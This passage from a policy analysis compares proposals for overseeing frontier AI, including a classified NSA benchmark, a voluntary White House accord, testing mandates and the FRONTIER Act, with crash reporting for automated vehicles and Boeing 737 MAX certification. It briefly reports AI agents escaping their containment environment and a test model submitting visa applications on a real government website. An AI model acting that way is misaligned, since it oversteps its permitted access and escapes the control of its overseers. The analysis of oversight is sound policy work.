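The order doesn't say why the benchmark must be classified, but its aims suggest several reasons. One aim is to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, lists the defence of military and civilian government systems first among the order's provisions. A public ranking of models by their skill in cyberattacks would help criminals choose which to use and foreign spies choose which to steal.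 The tests might also reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard to stop.

Published tests also lose their value because developers may train models on them, on purpose or by accident. Max Fenkell, who heads policy at Scale, told FedScoop that it was essential to build DualChem from material that models had not been trained on. Companies may also show officials more if they expect confidentiality, which the order requires.

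The government argues for central control because the risks cross departmental lines. The order says they "require coordinated action" across the executive branch. One process is also easier for companies than separate demands from the NSA, CISA and Commerce. Trump also presents light regulation as a reason for America's lead in AI.

The critics mostly accept that some material must stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the classified benchmark, but asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. At present, a company refused early access cannot tell whether officials had a good reason or preferred its competitor.

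DualChem suggests that the NSA could keep its tests secret and still publish some results. Scale withheld test material but published the number of questions, the subjects and the overall scores. The NSA could likewise publish yearly totals of how many models it assessed, how many met the threshold, and how often a developer refused access. If it had assessed 20 models and designated all 20, for example, Congress could ask whether the threshold distinguished between models at all. Such totals would do little to help an attacker. They would not show whether any single decision was right, so somebody outside the NSA would still have to review a sample of cases.

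### The White House Accord

The executive order deals with what models can do, but after the summer's incidents the White House also sought promises from companies about their own conduct. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

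They agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their AI systems behave as intended, Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing.

By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. This matters because the second promise is about effort, so an incident alone does not prove that a company broke it. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a real State Department website. To judge whether Anthropic had kept its promise, someone would have to examine what it had done to prevent such behaviour. An auditor could do so, but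 the government would learn the answer only if the auditor or the company had to pass it on.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its tasks, as quoted by Hindustan Times, are to keep America in the lead and to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, infrastructure operators and the public. This work could include overseeing the accord, but checking whether companies keep their promises is different from helping them stay ahead.

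Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also helps to lead the Force. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and can demand documents from them. Ferguson could help the Force understand what went wrong in the summer, but his agency is investigating companies that the Force wants to win.

### A mandatory test with a deadline

Some people want Congress to replace these voluntary arrangements with a mandatory test. OpenAI proposed one on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the proposal. Under the proposal, CAISI, as the centre was then called, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model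 anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes one team four weeks, the deadline is also four weeks, and the centre has two teams. If two developers submit models at the same time, the centre can test both. If five do, it can test two properly and let three through untested, or give each model 40% of the planned work, even though every developer has obeyed the law.

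Two teams could complete 26 evaluations a year, but they could still fall behind with only 20 models to test, because companies often release models soon after their competitors do. A developer could also use up the testing period by handing over an incomplete version of its model or answering questions slowly, unless the law started that period only once the testers had full access.

Abolishing the deadline would make understaffing a problem for the companies instead of the public, because every model, including the harmless ones, would wait until a team was free. A deadline is a reasonable protection against that. But Congress would need to know how often the centre ran out of time, so it could require the centre to publish a list of unfinished evaluations. A long list would be a clear sign that the centre needed more staff or that the law required too much of it.

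More funding would help only gradually. The British institute, with its far larger budget, spent five months building a test that a new model then passed on every attempt. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how much AI systems are speeding up their own development. Hiring more testers won't produce meaningful results on either until someone works out a method.

Anthropic proposed a stricter regime eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, the proposal was modelled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A bad result would have consequences, which OpenAI's proposal doesn't guarantee. But legislators would still have to decide what happens to a model whose test isn't finished in time.

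### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on company reports and private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, and each tier has the duties of those below it as well as its own.

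| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Register; publish a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
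| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The tiers would close part of a gap in California's law. The hypothetical startup that raised $2 billion but earned only $40 million a year would escape most of California's requirements. Over three years it would earn $120 million, so if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development, it would count as large under the federal bill. It would then have to register, and to report catastrophic risks from a model it used only internally.

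As introduced, the bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The term includes any theft of model weights and any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, since the agents escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them, though a company might dispute what counts as losing control. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

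Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules and license the verification organisations. This official would combine several roles, as the NSA director does, but with more outside checks. The under secretary would have to consult the public on new rules and would keep a public register of developers. Large developers would have to publish redacted versions of their audit reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

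According to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarises bills, the public would not be able to obtain the verifiers' assessment reports through freedom-of-information requests. The sponsors' summary mentions no power for the under secretary to inspect a developer or demand documents. The verification organisations could see unredacted records at any time, but only at very large developers. For other developers, the under secretary would mostly depend on what the companies and their yearly auditors reported.

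The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bar is high, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk involves harm on about the same scale as California's definition. A verification organisation that found such a danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

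These limits would help officials correct a mistaken order. The Secretary would have to give the reasons for the order, state the conditions for lifting the restrictions and send Congress a copy. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If such rules had applied to the suspension of Anthropic's model, Congress would have had a written finding to examine. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the suspension prevented serious harm or kept a useful product from its customers.

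One of the other proposals before Congress, Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would let a cabinet secretary decide by regulation which models and developers pose significant risks. That would make the rules easier to update than a fixed computing threshold, although regulations can also take years. Khan points out that officials still haven't settled what counts as a reportable incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

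### Preemption and what states can learn

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. As introduced, it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at, so it may cover existing laws despite the word "new". State laws that protect minors or regulate companies using AI systems would remain.

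Industry groups argue that companies need one set of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel on 1 December that conflicting requirements cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI. The small-business argument is also weaker here, because few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations.

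A state attorney general could still choose to receive the federal incident reports and help enforce the law. Because the federal definition is broader, California might well hear about more incidents than it does now. But California's legislature could no longer change the reporting rules in response to what the state learned; only federal officials could.

The country would also lose the chance to compare different rules. The three state laws now share a definition, so there is little to compare, but any state could try a different one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia also opposed an earlier federal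 draft that would have frozen state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

Preemption could leave a period with no working rules. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and, according to PolicyRisk, to set up a confidential way to report incidents. If the state laws lapsed as soon as the president signed the bill, a developer might have nobody to report to for up to six months. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's proposal, where the gap could last years because the federal tests don't exist yet. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was running.

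The administration has tried to override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center says neither the president nor the FTC has this power.

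Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. LegiScan's legislative database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Trump can still veto legislation, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

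Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would replace the ban on state rules with a federal minimum, so states could keep or pass stronger public protections. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

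A federal minimum would let states keep experimenting, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require developers to report near misses, which the federal law leaves out, but allow them 15 days instead of the federal 72 hours. A company that wanted to avoid the extra reports could argue in court that the slower deadline made the state law weaker. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how a judge would rule.

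## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Congress is debating whether frontier developers should also report incidents. Automated vehicles run on AI systems that companies test and use among the public, so the order provides about five years of evidence on how compulsory incident reporting works.

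NHTSA issued the order under an existing statute that lets it require anyone to file reports or answer questions. It has since amended the order three times. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, has to wait for the legislature to change what counts as a critical safety incident.

### Who reports, and which crashes count

The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. Millions of cars, most of them privately owned, have Level 2 assistance.

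NHTSA serves the order on each company by name and had named 106 by May 2026. These companies must report crashes on public roads even if the vehicle is a prototype. A carmaker therefore can't argue, as an AI developer might in Europe, that the rules don't apply because it is still testing.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can also count as involved if it contributed to someone else's crash, for example by braking suddenly. The company must report a crash if its system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This window prevents a company from leaving out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

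The deadline depends on the most serious result of the crash.

| Most serious result | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
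| Smaller property damage | 15th of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle in the crash | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, and it counts even if the company has not verified it. Companies have less room for interpretation here than under California's AI law, which never defines "discover". A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

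NHTSA publishes the reports in a file it updates every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the order but objects that companies can hide critical details this way. Without the version, for example, an outside researcher can't tell whether crashes became rarer after a software update.

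NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, plus around 450 updates to earlier ones. About 5,400 of the new reports would concern automated driving systems, and about 3,700 would concern Level 2 driver assistance. These are planning estimates, but NHTSA says the Level 2 figure is consistent with the number of reports it has received under the current rules.

### Industry objections and the 2025 amendment

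The original order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). In late 2024, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order and called the data collection "excessive", according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters investigation. The article also reports that Tesla strongly disliked the order and thought the data could mislead consumers.

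NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it from June 2025. It extended the shortest deadline from one day to five and introduced the $1,000 threshold for some minor crashes. When a crash involves several companies, usually only one of them now has to report it. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or update a report when they have learned nothing new.

These changes cut the estimated work from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency estimates that a report takes two hours, one for an engineer and one split among two managers and a lawyer. With about 110 companies reporting, the average is roughly 175 hours a year per company, or a little over four weeks of one person's time, but some companies file many more reports than others, so their hours can differ greatly from the average.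 Some public commenters on the order disputed the estimates, and NHTSA replied in the same document that complex crashes take longer but many reports are straightforward.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' trade group, asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, partly because a company can send what it knows and add the rest later. Marsh (2026), who runs a small company called Robo Shepherd, argued in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that "crash" is a loaded term that includes many events manufacturers can't influence.

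NHTSA answered that a broad, objective definition means companies don't have to judge whether an event qualifies. The amendment partly meets Marsh's concern anyway, since companies no longer have to report many minor collisions in which another driver hits a stationary automated car. NHTSA narrowed the order using facts that are fairly easy to establish, such as the cost of the damage and which vehicle struck the other. Under California's law, a developer instead has to decide whether an event shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

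The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version, but the agency plans a regulation that would make the reporting requirements permanent.

### Why the firm with more crashes may be safer

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from the number of reports. Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send their makers detailed data almost immediately, while other makers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

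In an invented example, Company A's cars send data automatically, so it detects every crash. Company B relies mostly on customers to report crashes and learns of 60% of them.

| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Crashes that occur | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes that the company reports | 100 | 30 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 3 |
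| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |

Company A files more than three times as many reports as Company B, although its cars crash less than half as often per mile. If NHTSA had the mileage, it could see that Company B has the higher rate, but it would still underestimate the difference. If Company B heard about only 15 of its crashes, its reported rate would be 1.5 per million miles and it would look safer than Company A. A regulator that published such rates without checking how companies detect crashes would give them a reason to monitor their cars less closely.

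By late 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data, according to Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with advanced assistance on the road and collected more real-time data than other companies. Tesla's share of the fatal crashes, about 89%, would be alarming if its cars had driven half the miles but unremarkable if they had driven 89% of them. Tesla is right that readers could misinterpret the reports, because they don't show what share of the miles its cars drove, but that is a better reason to collect mileage than to repeal the order.

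In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It describes the order as an early-warning system for finding defects and says the order is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a single well-described crash can reveal a dangerous fault. The agency can also ask for mileage once it has begun an investigation, but by then it has already decided which company to investigate, and a crash rate might have changed that decision. Reporting an annual mileage total would probably add little work for a robotaxi company, which runs its own fleet. It would be harder for makers of Level 2 systems whose cars record little about when drivers use them.

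Even with good rates, a comparison would have to allow for where the cars drive, since a car in a crowded city centre meets more hazards per mile than one on an empty highway. Comparisons over time are also difficult. The number of reports could have fallen after June 2025 simply because NHTSA stopped requiring some of them.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had classified the frontal collision as a side impact and had then pulled forward. The woman survived with serious injuries.

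Cruise gave NHTSA a video the day after the crash that included the movement after the impact. It then filed its one-day report, but the written description in that report did not mention the dragging, and neither did the ten-day report. Cruise first disclosed the dragging in writing in an update the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

Cruise's staff also tried to show officials the video in meetings. The company's outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, found that Cruise intended to play the whole video each time but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise sent the video to those officials in the following weeks. Even when the video played in full, nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car was dragging the woman, and two people familiar with the recording said this part was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's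 *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

Some of the employees who briefed officials didn't know about it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that colleagues who knew had not told them, so they found out while watching the video with the officials. Like the incident leaders at OpenAI in July 2026, they could not have given a complete account.

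According to Luu, who summarised the lawyers' findings, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what the company had shown. The video may have been interrupted, or officials may have missed a detail that nobody mentioned. In either case, the DMV did not have the information it needed from Cruise in time.

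The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 to update their software. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's staff, according to Fortune (2024). By the end of 2024, General Motors was closing the robotaxi business.

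| Authority | What it knew in the first weeks | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | It had the full video from 3 October, but two written reports omitted the dragging | Investigate defects, oversee recalls and penalise incomplete reports | Agreed a $1.5 million penalty with Cruise in September 2024 |
| California DMV | By its own account, only part of the video until another agency told it about the dragging | Suspend the permit for driverless cars | Suspended the permit after 22 days |
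| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise delayed giving it a full account | Regulate paid rides and penalise operators | Ordered Cruise to justify its conduct, and later fined it |

NHTSA had the best evidence from the start, but the DMV had the power to stop Cruise from running cars without a human driver in California. The delay might have been shorter if the agencies had routinely shared evidence of serious crashes. NHTSA now aims to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws with uniform federal rules, which would spare companies from reporting the same crash in several formats. But California's permit gave officials the quickest way to act against Cruise, and a federal system would need an equally fast way to act.

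NHTSA's penalty was small compared with the loss of the permit, but it came with closer supervision. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting, report regularly on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). ABC7 News' *NHTSA* gives the term of this supervision as two years, with an option for a third. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith and had provided more detail in later reports.

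The omission mattered even though NHTSA already had the video, because the agency publishes the written reports, and anyone who read only those would have thought that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped. A written report also commits the company to an account that officials can compare with other evidence. NHTSA could penalise Cruise because its account did not match the evidence.

The state utilities commission used the company's own investigation. Cruise offered to settle on 5 January 2024, and a week later a judge at the commission told it to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to its request for approval of the settlement, as Cruise (2024) noted in a filing. The lawyers had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, reports that they criticised poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality.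 They also criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its duty of disclosure and found that its leaders had been preoccupied with ensuring the media blamed the human driver.

ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the lawyers did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise and General Motors were the lawyers' clients, so that conclusion calls for some caution. But the lawyers' report was damaging to Cruise in most other respects, and its explanation, that informed employees failed to brief the people speaking to officials, does not require that anyone intended to deceive.

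Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to require independent verification of crash reports. The agency refused because verification would delay the reports and add work. It says it already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. These checks may work well when a robotaxi hits somebody on a city street, where there are witnesses and cameras, but they probably work less well when a private car crashes on an empty road at night, particularly if the police never learn that its driver-assistance system was on.

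### What the reports led to

By late 2024, NHTSA had used the data in investigations of crashes involving six companies, including Tesla and Cruise. In 2026 the agency added that reports on Level 2 systems had informed "numerous" investigations, which was one reason it rejected a proposal to exempt those systems. This is good evidence that officials read the reports and act on them. It is harder to show that a report caused a particular recall. Cruise, for example, recalled its cars after losing its permit, and NHTSA had the video before any written report.

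The reports' clearest effect was a change to the order itself. After reviewing thousands of them, NHTSA concluded that reports of minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on, and in 2025 it stopped requiring many of those. If it had started with a narrow rule instead of a broad one, it would have had much less evidence about what it was missing.

Several problems that concerned officials in 2026 may never have appeared in the crash reports. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo, the largest US operator of paid robotaxi rides, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. In July the government urged developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's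 *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA is now planning standards for how automated vehicles must behave, with tests to measure their performance.

These failures don't necessarily involve a collision. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing and doesn't hit anyone, its operator has no crash to report under the order. NHTSA can still hear about it from the school, a parent or the press, and investigate. But in May 2026 it declined to make companies report near misses, because of the extra work. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme the next month. That programme was another possible way to learn more. For now, the agency depends on bystanders to notice dangerous manoeuvres, even though the cars' own cameras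 have probably recorded them.

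## Aviation: delegated certification and confidential reporting

Since 1975, pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses to a federal agency largely without fear of punishment. Despite this, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner without properly understanding part of its flight-control software. That software played a critical role in two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people.

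### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA must approve a new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The law lets the agency delegate some examining and testing to qualified people outside government, and on the 737 MAX it delegated a large share to a unit inside Boeing. The unit's members, called authorised representatives, were Boeing employees who judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the agency's rules. An FAA office supervised the unit and did the certification work that the agency had kept for itself.

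Two reviews describe how this worked. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that studied the certification of the flight controls for about five months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, covers the whole programme. The staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. Both reviews conclude that the FAA knew too little about the software, though the House report is much harsher in tone.

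The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected how it handled in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), relying on a single sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. If that sensor failed and wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

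### What the FAA didn't hear about

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says this turned a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its earlier analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, and it did not consistently update the safety documents.

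Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign's approval. The removal kept pilots from learning that MCAS existed. It also left the FAA board that evaluates pilot training without full information about the system, so the board could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

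The House investigators documented other information that stayed inside Boeing.

| What Boeing knew | Since when | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| One of its test pilots took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | November 2012 | No evidence that Boeing told it |
| An authorised representative was worried about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation | June 2016 | The representative did not pass on the concern |
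| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | August 2017 | Nothing until after the first crash |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the slower test result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share those documents. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification of MCAS and found no breach of the rules, so stricter enforcement of those rules might have changed little.

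The FAA and Boeing also failed to share information internally. The FAA offices responsible for different parts of the certification communicated poorly with one another. At Boeing, the chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, so even a frank conversation between him and the FAA might not have uncovered the problem.

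Boeing also had a reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

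In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of a problem with the independence of people the FAA relied on, although the survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision.

### The defence of delegation

The House staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether the FAA's system of delegation was desirable. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate because this gives them access to expertise, and it considered extensive delegation safe in itself if the authority stays involved. In a covering letter, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that the FAA's certification process had played a major role in an exemplary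 safety record. Over five years, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

That safety record is good evidence that the system as a whole worked, but weaker evidence that delegation did, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep aircraft safe. The record is also slow to show a decline. If the FAA's checks had weakened over several years, crashes might still have been too rare for anybody to notice the change.

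The FAA would struggle to do all the work itself. The review found that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects. Ending delegation would have given this office far more work. But an authority with too few experts also can't supervise the people it delegates to. The same is true of a government that relies on outside auditors to check AI developers. The reviewers therefore recommended more experienced staff, earlier FAA involvement, and new "feedback paths" so that the agency would learn of design changes during certification. They also wanted authorised representatives to be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

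### The forecast of 15 crashes

The first crash, Lion Air flight 610, killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. A draft of the directive had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. In early December, FAA staff projected that leaving MCAS as it was, even with the directive in force, would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life.

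The aircraft kept flying, and the FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. It expected the directive to protect passengers until Boeing changed the software, which the agency thought would happen by July 2019. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft.

The forecast may have looked less alarming at the time than it does now. The House staff point out that it amounts to one crash every two years, but the FAA was assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, and only 387 were in service by March 2019. If the risk per aircraft was constant, the chance of a fatal crash among those 387 aircraft in the seven months before the expected fix was roughly 2%. An official could have thought that low enough to wait, although it is very high by the standards of modern aviation.

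The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the figure were one in ten, the same calculation would give a chance of about 20%. The FAA had reason to doubt its assumption. By December, MCAS had malfunctioned on two known flights, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. On the first, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The second flight crashed. Two flights are far too few to calculate a rate, but they fit poorly with a failure rate of 1%. Boeing's simulator result would have been further evidence against the assumption, if the FAA had known about it.

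The analysis went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on 11 December. It is unclear how much further it went, because the FAA would not tell the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure which FAA leaders knew about it. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said a year later that he was not familiar with the details, but he agreed when committee staff said the FAA had decided the software changes could wait.

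The FAA's explanation also changed. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it prepared the estimate. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided Boeing must change the design. The FAA therefore had enough information to reconsider whether the aircraft should fly in the meantime.

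Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 89 days after the review board met, and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### The reforms and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose details of systems that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew, and to tell the FAA about later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. Supervisors who interfere with employees working on the FAA's behalf can face civil penalties. These provisions address the gaps in the MAX case, including the late redesign.

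The FAA also set up a board to examine Boeing's redesign of the MCAS software. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the board as an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. Some of them worked for the FAA, but none had taken part in certifying the MAX. The board gave the agency a second opinion on the redesign, but its task did not include evaluating the certification system.

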